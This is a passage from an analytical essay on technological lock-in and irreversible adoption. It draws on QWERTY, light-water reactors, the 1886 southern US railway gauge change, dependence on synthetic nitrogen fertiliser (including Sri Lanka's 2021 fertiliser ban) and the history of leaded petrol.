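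Relaxing these assumptions can strengthen the result. Arthur found that lock-in can become more likely when buyers try to predict which technology will win, because they may all choose the one they expect others to choose.

Liebowitz and Margolis's assumption about ownership fits reactors badly. These critics of Arthur argue that the owner of a better technology can afford to lose more at the start because it has more to gain from winning the market. General Electric and Westinghouse did both sell plants at a loss to win the market, but selling at a loss favours the better design only if its owner knows that it is better and has the money to act on that knowledge. In 1963 the companies with the money were the ones that had worked on naval and other government reactors.

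### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three claims that people often run together:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A factory may use the same power system for decades because its owner chose well.
- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret the choice, but it was not a mistake given what they knew.
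- In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better choice that was feasible, or could have known of it, and still did not take it.

They argue that only the third-degree claim shows that a market has failed. Anyone who makes this claim has to identify a feasible arrangement that would have produced the better result, and account for that arrangement's cost.

They chose the QWERTY keyboard as their main target because Paul David had made this strong kind of claim about it, writing that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

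Liebowitz and Margolis argued against this claim in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and, for general readers, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The US Navy study that David had cited was hard to find, and a copy eventually turned up with an organisation that promoted the Dvorak keyboard. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 typists given more training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the study compared the first and last tests for Dvorak, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for QWERTY, which hid much of the early improvement on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests, instead of using only the first, was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also found a report that August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, had run the experiment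 himself.

A later test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, had the opposite result. Ten typists had to train four hours a day for more than 25 days just to regain their old speeds on the new keyboard. They then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster.

This is good evidence that an employer in the 1950s had no reason to retrain its typists, but weaker evidence about which keyboard is better for beginners, because everyone in the test already knew QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY had serious competition. In 1889 a typist using a rival layout reached 142 words a minute in a five-minute demonstration, so QWERTY did not win merely because nobody could type quickly on anything else. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, went further, arguing that QWERTY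 and its French and German variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

David replied that his critics had misunderstood what path dependence implies. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, he argued that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. That seems right, and it means the theory doesn't need QWERTY as proof that markets pick bad standards. But David also gives up the most striking part of his original article, the claim that the world is typing on the wrong keyboard.

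### Was there a better reactor?

Cowan writes in the abstract that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies". Gas-cooled reactors can run hotter than light-water reactors, so they turn more of their heat into electricity. Canadian heavy-water reactors can refuel without shutting down, and in their early decades they were among the most reliable in the world. A light-water reactor that loses its cooling water can melt its fuel within hours, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011.

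Other reactor designs also had serious problems. Britain ordered a gas-cooled station at Dungeness in 1965, but it did not produce electricity until 1983. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, broke down so often that its owner closed it in 1989 after about ten years. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl used graphite as its moderator. South Korea operated both heavy-water and pressurised-water reactors, and its later orders were all for pressurised-water reactors.

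These failures are hard to weigh. If Arthur is right, designs with few users will perform badly because few people have had the chance to improve them, so the rivals would have done poorly even if they had more potential than the light-water reactor. Canada's reactors are the best evidence available, since that design had decades of development and a loyal home market. They proved competitive, but not so clearly better that most other buyers chose them. Both the second-degree and third-degree claims therefore remain unproven for reactors, though the second-degree claim is plausible.

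Liebowitz and Margolis do not regard a second-degree error as a failure. This is reasonable when judging people in the past, but less helpful to someone choosing a technology now. What people know when they choose depends partly on how much they have spent finding out. Liebowitz and Margolis come close to accepting this when they discuss a later model by Cowan, in which each trial of a technology improves it and reveals more about its merits. They agree that a planner could do better in that model by paying for experiments that individual buyers would not pay for, and they class the resulting error as third-degree.

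Reactors are a case of learning by doing, because nobody can find out what a type of power station costs without building several. Waiting alone would have taught the United States little. In 1954 its Atomic Energy Commission began a programme to build five experimental types, including a fast breeder and a sodium-graphite reactor. But small prototypes provided little information about the cost of large plants, and the rush of orders in 1966 and 1967 went to light-water reactors before the other designs had produced many results. The country could have kept the choice open more cheaply by limiting the number of large orders until the first few plants had run for some years, while building one or two large plants of another type. Whether that would have been worth the delay depends on how good the other designs could have become, which is still unknown.

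### The southern railways change gauge

Some standards are easier to abandon than their history suggests. In the early 1880s most railways in the southern United States had their rails 5 feet apart, while almost all the rest of the country used 4 feet 8½ inches. Trains could not cross between the two networks, so workers at the border lifted each wagon with a steam hoist and changed its wheels. This took time, and the wagons then ran slowly and could tip over on curves.

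No southern railway could solve the problem alone. A line in the interior that changed its gauge would have cut itself off from its neighbours, and a line on the border would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the railways converted together. Traffic stopped on 30 May 1886, and over about 36 hours crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard for trains to run on both. The share of southern track that standard-gauge trains could use rose from 29 per cent in 1885 to 92 per cent in 1887.

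The exit cost was modest. Gross puts the total at $1.2 million or more, about $92 a mile. One company spent nearly twice as much per mile, but its total bill was only about 1.6 times what breaks in gauge had directly cost it each year, so it could recover the money in less than two years.

This is the kind of escape that Liebowitz and Margolis expect when everyone would gain by moving together. But a cartel organised it. The southern railways and steamship lines had formed an association in 1875 to fix prices, and through it they could agree on a date and keep the profits. On the shorter routes that Gross studied, the railways took freight from steamships, raising their share from 40 to 56 per cent, but freight rates did not fall, and he found no sign that the change affected total shipments. Gross thinks the change might not have happened at that time or on that scale without collusion or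 mergers. Congress outlawed such cartels four years after the change.

The new standard gauge was not clearly better. Engineers still disagree about the ideal gauge, but they tend to prefer one wider than the standard for its speed, stability and capacity. The southern railways gave up a wider gauge because matching their neighbours' track mattered more to them.

A country could not leave light water the way the southern railways changed gauge, by agreeing on a date. The railways had to match because their trains ran on one another's tracks, whereas a gas-cooled power station can feed the same grid as a light-water one. Light water stays in place because its builders, operators and regulators have experience with it and factories already make its fuel. A rival has to build up its own experience and factories. The southern railways also moved to a gauge that others had used for half a century,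 and they adjusted track they already owned. A light-water reactor cannot be converted into a gas-cooled one, and it may run for 60 years or more.

### The abandoned designs in 2025 and 2026

Several of the designs passed over in the 1960s have been revived. China has operated a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated plant commercially since December 2023. In 2025 Chinese researchers reported refuelling an experimental reactor in the Gobi Desert without shutting it down. Its fuel is dissolved in molten salt, an approach that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee tested from 1965 to 1969 before the US government dropped it. The Chinese team built on Oak Ridge's published results. By contrast, the makers of Fogbank kept few records, so their successors had much less to work with.

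An alternative reactor design needs an industry to supply it as well as published research. The developer TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and US regulators approved its construction in early 2026. The reactor needs more highly enriched uranium than ordinary light-water plants use. In 2022 the company announced a delay of at least two years because the only commercial supplier of that fuel was in Russia. The US government has since promised some of its limited stock to several developers, including TerraPower.

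Other buyers have continued to choose light-water reactors. In May 2025 Ontario approved construction of a small boiling-water reactor at Darlington, although Canada has its own heavy-water industry, and a month later the British government chose a small pressurised-water design from Rolls-Royce. Both designs use fuel that existing suppliers can make. No one yet knows whether the revived designs can produce cheaper electricity, because none has run in enough copies or for long enough to allow a fair comparison.

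## Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser: a dependence that billions of lives rest on

Without synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, the world would lack food for roughly half its people. This makes the fertiliser the strongest historical case for accepting a dependence that nobody can undo. Its effect is easier to estimate than that of settling on light-water reactors, where nobody knows what the world lost because the rival designs never had a full trial.

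Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but most plants cannot use it until lightning, bacteria or a factory has "fixed" it by combining it with another element. In the nineteenth century farmers got their fixed nitrogen from manure, from bacteria on the roots of clover and beans, and increasingly from nitrate deposits in Chile.

### Crookes's warning

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would soon run short of wheat. He counted 516.5 million people who lived on bread, and calculated that even if wheat-growing countries ploughed all their remaining suitable land, the extra harvest would keep up with population only until 1931. Farmers would then have to raise the average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre. Trials at Rothamsted in England suggested that they could, because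 nitrate and other minerals had tripled the wheat yield there. But the higher yield would require another 12 million tons of nitrate a year, about ten times what Chile exported, and would exhaust Chile's deposits within four years.

Crookes found the other sources inadequate. Guano was nearly exhausted, gasworks produced too little ammonia, and land sown too often with clover turned barren. Britain washed nitrogen worth £16 million a year into the sea as sewage, but nobody had found an effective way to put it back on the fields. He concluded that chemists would have to fix nitrogen from the air. He estimated that electricity from Niagara Falls could produce nitrate for £5 a ton, when Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s.

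Crookes was concerned largely for "the great Caucasian race", which he expected to lose its lead to peoples who did not live on wheat. The Spectator likened his forecast to the "sensational" prediction of a coal famine that the economist William Stanley Jevons had made in 1865. Crookes got the date wrong. In 1931 the world had a glut of wheat, partly because farmers had kept finding new land for it. But he was right that nitrogen limited yields and that the natural supply could not support much larger harvests.

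### How the process works and how it spread

In the Haber-Bosch process, nitrogen from the air reacts with hydrogen over an iron catalyst at high temperature and pressure:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃.

The product is ammonia, which factories turn into urea and other fertilisers. Most of them take the hydrogen from natural gas.

The German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated the reaction to visitors from the chemical company BASF in July 1909. According to Smil (1999), the head of BASF's laboratories was horrified by the pressure of 100 atmospheres, because a vessel at only seven had just blown up. Carl Bosch, who ran the company's nitrogen research, answered, "It should be risked." BASF began commercial production in September 1913.

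Farmers adopted the new fertiliser slowly. Germany used its ammonia for explosives during the First World War, and the Depression and the Second World War held the industry back. Smil (1999) reported in *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture* that in 1950 fewer than half of US maize fields received any inorganic nitrogen, and that it supplied less than 2 per cent of the nitrogen on China's fields. By the late 1990s these shares had reached 99 and 75 per cent, and the world was using about 23 times as much nitrogen fertiliser as in 1950.

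### How many people it feeds

Smil estimated the dependence in two ways. The first traces nitrogen from fertiliser to food. In the mid-1990s, synthetic fertiliser supplied about half the nitrogen in harvested crops, and crops supplied about 85 per cent of the protein people ate, either directly or through animals. Multiplying the two shares suggests that roughly 40 per cent of the world's dietary protein depended on synthetic fertiliser.

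His second method starts from 1900, when farmers with almost no synthetic fertiliser fed 1.625 billion people on about 850 million hectares. The same methods on the 1.5 billion hectares of the 1990s would feed 2.9 billion, or 3.2 billion with food from grazing and fishing. That was 53 per cent of the population in 1999, fed on the meagre diets of 1900. On the average diet of the 1990s, the same farming could feed only 40 per cent. By this method, between 47 and 60 per cent of people would be without food, a larger share than by the first method, partly because the second assumes that farming would not have improved in any other way.

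*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) assumes that improvements other than nitrogen fertiliser would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. On that assumption, Haber-Bosch nitrogen fed 44 per cent of the world's people in 2000 and 48 per cent, or about 3.2 billion, in 2008. If better seeds and machines could instead have added 40 per cent without extra nitrogen, a proportional calculation lowers the share in 2000 to about 35 per cent.

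None of these figures measures how many people would starve without the fertiliser if everyone ate as frugally as possible, because much of the fertiliser in rich countries is used to produce meat and milk that people could do without. Smil therefore made a separate estimate for poor countries, where people could cut little from their diets. At least 2.2 billion people there, he estimated, depended on the process for survival.

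### Why exit closed

Smil's figures also give a rough date for when the world could no longer give up synthetic nitrogen. If farming without it could support about 3 billion people, the 2.5 billion alive in 1950 could still have managed, though with difficulty. The population passed 3 billion around 1960. It kept growing because there was enough food, and each extra billion people increased the harm that giving up the fertiliser would do.

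Dependence on synthetic nitrogen differs from the lock-in of railway gauges, which the southern US railways escaped by agreeing on a date to switch. Even if every farmer in the world agreed to give up synthetic nitrogen on the same day, the harvest would be too small to feed everyone.

People could reduce their dependence on synthetic nitrogen. Smil calculated that if the world shared its food equally and ate simply, it could manage with a harvest about 10 per cent smaller, but synthetic ammonia would still have to supply at least a third of the nitrogen in its crops. Recycling more waste and planting more legumes would also help, though not enough in crowded countries such as China, Egypt and Indonesia. In future, a smaller population or crops that need less nitrogen might make it possible to stop using synthetic ammonia. Making the hydrogen for ammonia from water with clean electricity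 would end the reliance on natural gas but not on ammonia itself.

### Sri Lanka's ban

Sri Lanka tried to end its dependence on synthetic fertiliser suddenly. It imported more than 95 per cent of its fertiliser and had planned a gradual move towards organic farming, but on 22 April 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced a ban on importing agrochemicals, which took legal effect on 6 May (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025, *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*). The government cited public health, especially a kidney disease of unknown cause, but Drechsel and colleagues found no study that justified a nationwide ban. The government was also short of foreign currency, and fertiliser imports and subsidies cost it about $400 million a year.

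In August, before the main harvest, Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu predicted lower yields, lost export earnings and a larger bill for imported food in *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems* (2021). According to IFDC, a fertiliser research centre, the government had replaced the outright ban with import licences on 31 July, but imports remained very low. After protests, the government lifted the remaining restrictions on 24 November, well into the main rice season, which runs from September to March.

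Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023), in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, found that Sri Lanka's fertiliser imports fell by more than 99 per cent within four months. Rice yields in the main season dropped from 4,500 kilograms a hectare in 2020 to below 3,000 in 2022, over 30 per cent less than the average of the previous nine years, while farmers planted as much land as before. Sri Lanka normally grows all its own rice, but Global Press Journal reported that its rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 in 2021, mostly in the last two months of the year.

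*When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (2026), an update by the same three economists, estimates that rice yields fell by about 25 per cent after allowing for the weather. In its model of the economy, the ban cost the average person the equivalent of 7.3 per cent of income and the average farmer 19.5 per cent. Their 2023 paper put the average loss at only 1.5 per cent, but it modelled the ban as a price rise that halved fertiliser use, whereas the new model limits the quantity directly. The measured yields are much firmer evidence than the modelled losses in either paper.

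It is unclear whether the ban even saved foreign currency. *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026), the slides for the new model, reports that an estimated $596 million in lost farm exports offset 48 per cent of a $1.25 billion saving on imports, leaving a net gain. But that saving is about three times what Sri Lanka had been spending each year on fertiliser imports and subsidies. If the true saving was closer to $400 million, the ban lost more currency than it saved.

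### The ban and the currency crisis

Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency in 2022, and protesters drove Rajapaksa from office. The currency shortage was more a cause of the fertiliser ban than a result of it, though the ban made the shortage worse by reducing exports and increasing rice imports. The economic crisis began in 2019, the pandemic then cut off income from tourism, and the government had been restricting other imports since 2020. These dates do not support the foreign commentators quoted in Land and Climate Review's *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka’s financial crisis?*, who said the organic policy had caused the collapse.

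The crisis also prolonged the fertiliser shortage. Drechsel and colleagues explain that after November, importers could not provide the bank guarantees they needed to buy abroad, and supplies improved only slowly in 2023. World prices were also very high. The poor harvests later in 2022 therefore cannot be blamed on the ban alone.

Ghose and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the ban from that of the wider crisis by comparing exporters of crops that need a lot of fertiliser with exporters of crops that need less, since the crisis affected both. Exports by the first group fell by 35 per cent relative to the second in the four quarters after the ban. Niwarthana, Dissanayake and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Chemical Fertilizer Ban on the Paddy Sector*, found that rice production fell overall, but found no significant effect on yield or income in a matched sample of farms. They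 attributed the lack of a significant effect to the ban's quick reversal. A comparison between farms may miss much of the effect of a shortage that hit nearly all of them, so the national yields seem the better guide.

A slower move away from synthetic fertiliser would have been less painful for Sri Lanka, but it would still have failed. Drechsel and colleagues modelled a transition over several years in which the country composted 80 to 90 per cent of its biodegradable waste, collected nearly all its sewage sludge and used much more manure. The rice crop alone would still have been short of about 32,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, nearly half its need. Filling the gap with imported seaweed fertiliser would have cost $159 million a year, while urea for the whole rice crop had cost about $114 million. Sri Lanka could at least buy rice from countries that still used synthetic nitrogen, which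 would be impossible if every country gave it up.

### Pollution, explosives and supply shocks

In 2005, by Erisman's account, farming used about 100 million tonnes of Haber-Bosch nitrogen, but people ate only 17 million tonnes in crops, meat and dairy products. Much of the rest escapes into water and air. It feeds algal blooms, drives out wild plants and adds nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas, to the atmosphere. Some of this damage would continue after farmers stopped using the fertiliser, since nitrate can stay in groundwater for decades. Making the ammonia also uses about 1 per cent of the world's energy.

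The process let Germany make explosives when the Allies cut it off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War. Erisman links explosives from synthetic ammonia to between 100 and 150 million deaths in the twentieth century's armed conflicts. The process itself must have caused fewer deaths, since armies had other sources of nitrate and other weapons. But it probably lengthened the First World War, and Haber had wanted it for munitions as well as for food.

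Dependence also exposes farmers to interruptions in the supply of gas and fertiliser. About a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which the Iran war effectively closed in 2026. The World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* reported the highest urea prices since 2022. In September, with the strait still closed, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) described prices and supplies as mixed. At the end of October, Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026) reported warnings of smaller harvests and higher food prices.

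Ghose and colleagues used their Sri Lankan model to estimate the effect of losing 36 per cent of fertiliser supply. The domestic price rises by 55 per cent and rice yields fall by 4.7 per cent, but average welfare falls by only about 0.2 per cent of income. In the same model, the near-total loss of imports in 2021 reduced average welfare by more than thirty times as much, because farmers can economise on scarce fertiliser but have no substitute when it is gone.

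The adopt-now rule assumes that a society can choose whether to leave a technology. A war can force it to leave and incur the exit cost *K*, however large. If the probability of a forced exit is *q*, the expected loss rises by up to *q* × *K*. With fertiliser, *K* is enormous, so it is worth spending a good deal to keep *q* small by spreading production among many countries and holding stocks. A society can keep substitutes for some technologies ready for an emergency, but it cannot keep in reserve a second agricultural system able to feed billions without synthetic fertiliser.

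### What people could have known in 1913

A choice can turn out well even if it wasn't justified at the time. In the two-period example, a government that adopts irreversibly and is lucky ends up with 14, compared with 10 for one that waited. Its choice looks wise, even though waiting had the higher expected value. To judge the choice fairly, we have to use the odds when it was made.

In 1913 an informed person could have known that nitrogen limited harvests, that Chile's nitrate deposits were finite, and that the new process worked. But nobody could have foreseen that it would feed nearly half of a population four times as large, or that so much of the nitrogen would end up in rivers and the air. Waiting would have taught people little about either outcome, because both depended on decades of heavy use.

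But nobody in 1913 had to commit irreversibly. If the process had proved disappointing, BASF could have closed its plant and farmers could have gone back to Chilean nitrate at a modest cost. When a technology is easy to abandon, the adopt-now rule requires only a modest immediate benefit, and a cheaper and more secure supply of fertiliser was enough. Given what people knew, building the plant to help produce food was justified. The harm they could best foresee was its use in war, which closing the plant later could not undo, and anyone who gave that harm enough weight could reasonably have refused.

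The dependence became irreversible later, roughly between 1950 and the 1970s, when farmers across Asia adopted high-yielding wheat and rice that needed heavy doses of nitrogen. By then the immediate benefit was much larger than in 1913, because populations were already growing fast and a ten-year delay would have meant hunger for people already alive. Giving up synthetic nitrogen would soon be impossible, so that benefit had to be weighed against lasting harm from pollution, which was serious but smaller than the harm of famine. That choice also looks justified without hindsight, although no government or company ever made it for the world as a whole.

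The way farmers used the fertiliser is harder to defend. According to Erisman, the share of applied nitrogen that cereal crops recovered fell from about 80 per cent in 1960 to 30 per cent in 2000. Some decline was unavoidable, since each extra dose adds less to the harvest. But governments that subsidised fertiliser, as Sri Lanka's did for decades, encouraged farmers to use more than their crops could take up, when a smaller amount could have fed as many people with less pollution.

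## Leaded petrol: harm that was learned late and could not be undone

Countries could give up leaded petrol at a modest cost, which is not true of synthetic fertiliser. But they could not undo the damage leaded petrol had done to people, above all to children's brains.

For most of the twentieth century, refiners added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. An engine knocks when its fuel ignites at the wrong moment, which wastes power and damages the engine. Higher compression gets more power from each gallon but makes knocking worse. By raising the fuel's octane rating, tetraethyl lead let carmakers build higher-compression engines.

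### Lead and its rivals

Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found in December 1921 that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead would treat a gallon of petrol for about a penny. Sales began in February 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive.

*ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) uses company papers to show that Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, knew of alternatives to lead. Midgley wrote in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking. Standard Oil already sold a benzene blend that one of its executives privately rated equal or superior to the leaded fuel, although benzene is also poisonous. According to Kovarik, about a pint and a half of ethanol (ordinary alcohol) in a gallon of fuel reduced knocking as much as three grams of tetraethyl lead.

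In 1925 the Ford Motor Company reported that alcohol cost between 10 and 20 cents a gallon to make. On those figures the ethanol would have cost 2 to 4 cents for each gallon of petrol, and would also have replaced some of the petrol. The immediate benefit of lead was therefore a saving of at most about three cents a gallon over the next best additive, rather than the whole value of better engines. Ford competed with General Motors, so its figures may have been optimistic, and producers would have needed time to make enough alcohol for the whole country.

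General Motors at first planned to move away from leaded petrol eventually. Geologists expected American oil to run short within a few decades, so the company wanted high-compression engines on the road that could later switch to alcohol. Then prospectors found more oil, and lead proved very profitable.

### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

Several scientists warned the company before sales began. One, the chemist Charles Kraus, had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger in 1922, Midgley replied that his company had given it serious thought but had no experimental data.

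In October 1924 five workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died within a week, some after hallucinations and violent fits. Others had already died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

The dead men had breathed concentrated vapour, which better equipment could contain. It was harder to tell whether the diluted additive would slowly poison people in the streets. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought it would. In an April 1925 speech, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the harm.

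The Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, called a conference for 20 May 1925. Kettering said there that other additives could not treat as much petrol as the country needed. Frank Howard of Standard Oil said that a possible hazard was no reason for the industry to give up something that had come "like a gift from heaven". Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, urged the companies to find something else. The New York World reported that the organisers had planned to hear from inventors of rival additives but dropped them at the last minute. The conference ended after a day without any comparison of lead with its alternatives, so nobody had established how large the immediate benefit of lead was.

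A committee of medical experts then had a few months to investigate. It examined garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities and found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. For the public's exposure, it relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. That result should have raised doubts, because a car that burned 500 gallons a year, each containing three grams of the additive, would have collected more than half a kilogram of lead in its engine annually.

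In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, and Ethyl resumed the sales it had suspended during the inquiry. But the committee warned that it had studied few people for a short time and that wider use might prove more dangerous, and it said the investigation must continue. One member, C. E. A. Winslow, recommended an intensive search for additives without lead. Kovarik found that nobody acted on either recommendation.

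### Why fifty years of use taught so little

From 1930 to 1976, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead. Such wide use did not by itself reveal the harm, partly because the harm was slow and spread thinly across many people. A child who lost a few IQ points looked like any other child, and no doctor could trace the loss to passing cars, so the harm was visible only in averages over many children.

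Almost no children had escaped exposure to lead, so averages were not very informative. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that in a survey conducted from 1976 to 1980, 99.8 per cent of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, at least 300 times the estimated pre-industrial level. Nearly 80 per cent had more than 10 micrograms.

This made the harm much harder to detect, because the first few micrograms do the most damage. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study in which IQ fell by 7.4 points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms, and by only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* IQ points between two groups, a study needs roughly

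16 × (15 ÷ *d*)²

children in each group, where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores. Comparing children at 30 micrograms with unexposed children, researchers would be looking for a difference of 9.9 points and would need 37 children in each group. If the least exposed children they can find are already at 10 micrograms, the difference shrinks to 2.5 points and they need 576. Even then they would measure only a quarter of the harm.

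If New York or Philadelphia had kept its ban on leaded petrol for a few decades, researchers might have had a partial comparison group, though lead also reached people through food, water and paint.

The last obstacle was that, from 1925, the lead industry paid for most of the research. Robert Kehoe, a university professor and Ethyl's medical director, ran it. He argued that people had always had lead in their bodies and that it was harmless below a threshold. His work set that threshold at 80 micrograms for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which a doctor would notice symptoms. Because he treated the lead levels found in everyone as natural, the spread of leaded petrol could not count as evidence against him. When the physician Randolph Byers reported in 1943 that 20 children with lead poisoning had behaviour problems, industry officials offered him research money. They threatened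 to sue after he refused it, and his research on the subject stopped.

Learning by doing therefore fails when harm builds up before anyone can see it, when everybody is exposed at once, or when the only people measuring have a stake in the result. Anyone who argues for learning by doing, including on the basis of the economist Joshua Gans's model of AI adoption, has to show that none of these conditions applies.

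### How Patterson found a comparison

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the problem by accident while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments supported him, finding far less lead in layers from before the industrial revolution than in recent ones. Those older layers gave researchers an unexposed comparison, which they could not get from any living population.

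Kehoe reviewed the 1965 paper and recommended publication so that others could refute it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, since some of the institute's board members worked for oil companies.

Patterson had shown that typical levels of lead were unnatural, but not that they were harmful. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, supplied much of the evidence of harm in the 1970s by collecting milk teeth, which record past exposure that blood does not. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after he allowed for their families' circumstances. Mike Sutton, in Chemistry World, puts the gap in average IQ at four points. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at fairly low exposures came in 1979.

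The national survey of 1976 to 1980 then linked lead in blood to petrol. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) showed that blood lead rose every summer, when Americans drove more, and fell over the years as refiners used less lead. They concluded that petrol had supplied about half the lead in people's blood during the 1970s.

As the evidence improved, US health authorities lowered the blood lead level they considered excessive for a child from 60 micrograms per decilitre before 1970 to 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, which pooled data from several countries, found lower IQ even in children whose blood lead had never exceeded 7.5 micrograms per decilitre, and no sign of a safe threshold.

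### The American phase-down and its price

The United States began to remove lead before most of this evidence existed, largely to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and carmakers chose to meet the standard with these converters, which lead ruins, so new cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also proposed limits on lead on health grounds in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recalls that the agency struggled to find scientists who would support the limits in public. Ethyl sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court ruled that the agency could act as a precaution without proof of actual harm.

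In 1985 the EPA decided to cut the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon to 0.1 grams by the following January. To estimate the cost, Schwartz and colleagues ran a model of the refining industry under each limit and took the difference. Their estimates for 1986 were:

| Effect of the lower limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
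| Illness and death linked to men's blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Less pollution of other kinds | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefit** | **7,821** |
| Extra refining cost | 608 |
| **Net benefit** | **7,213** |

The blood-pressure estimate was the largest. It was also the least certain, because the studies behind it were new, and the EPA did not rely on it. Without it, the net benefit was still $1,316 million. Drivers would save $1,101 million on maintenance and fuel, since lead corrodes spark plugs and exhausts. The rule would therefore have paid for itself even if lead had been harmless to health.

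The figure for children is too low. Schwartz and colleagues expected the rule to keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms in 1986 and counted about $3,500 in benefits for each. They assigned no value to preventing lasting damage, or to reducing lead exposure in children who would have been below 25 micrograms anyway.

Some older engines still needed a little lead to protect their valves. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986) reports the EPA's conclusion that 0.04 to 0.07 grams a gallon was enough, and the new limit allowed that much. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. The change was cheap partly because it was slow, so most owners replaced old cars as they wore out and never had to convert one. Banning lead overnight in 1970 would have cost far more.

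### A reversible technology with irreversible effects

Exposure fell quickly once countries removed lead from petrol. In the United States, the average blood lead level for children under six dropped from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997, and within a year the share of children above 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the fuel was first sold. Some light aircraft still use leaded fuel.

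The people exposed as children did not recover in the same way. The skeleton stores lead, and doctors cannot repair the damage lead has done to the brain. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports a 2022 estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or about 2.6 points a person. More than 170 million of them had childhood blood lead above the level that doctors considered worrying at the time. The IQ total depends on the assumed relation between blood lead and IQ, since nobody can test the same people without the lead.

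The lasting harm from leaded petrol, which counts towards the exit cost *K*, grew every year. In the two-period example, adopting is worthwhile only if *K* is below 8. Suppose stopping adds 1 to *K*, and each year of use before the harm is discovered adds 0.5. If people discover the harm after 4 years, *K* is 3 and adopting was a reasonable gamble. If discovery takes more than 14 years, *K* exceeds 8 and waiting would have been better, even though stopping is easy.

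Given what people knew in 1926, letting sales resume was a mistake. Lead was a known poison, the gain over other additives was small, and researchers could have learned a good deal by measuring street dust and following exposed workers before the fuel came into wide use. The case for adopting leaded petrol was much weaker than the case for synthetic fertiliser, where the alternative was hunger.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

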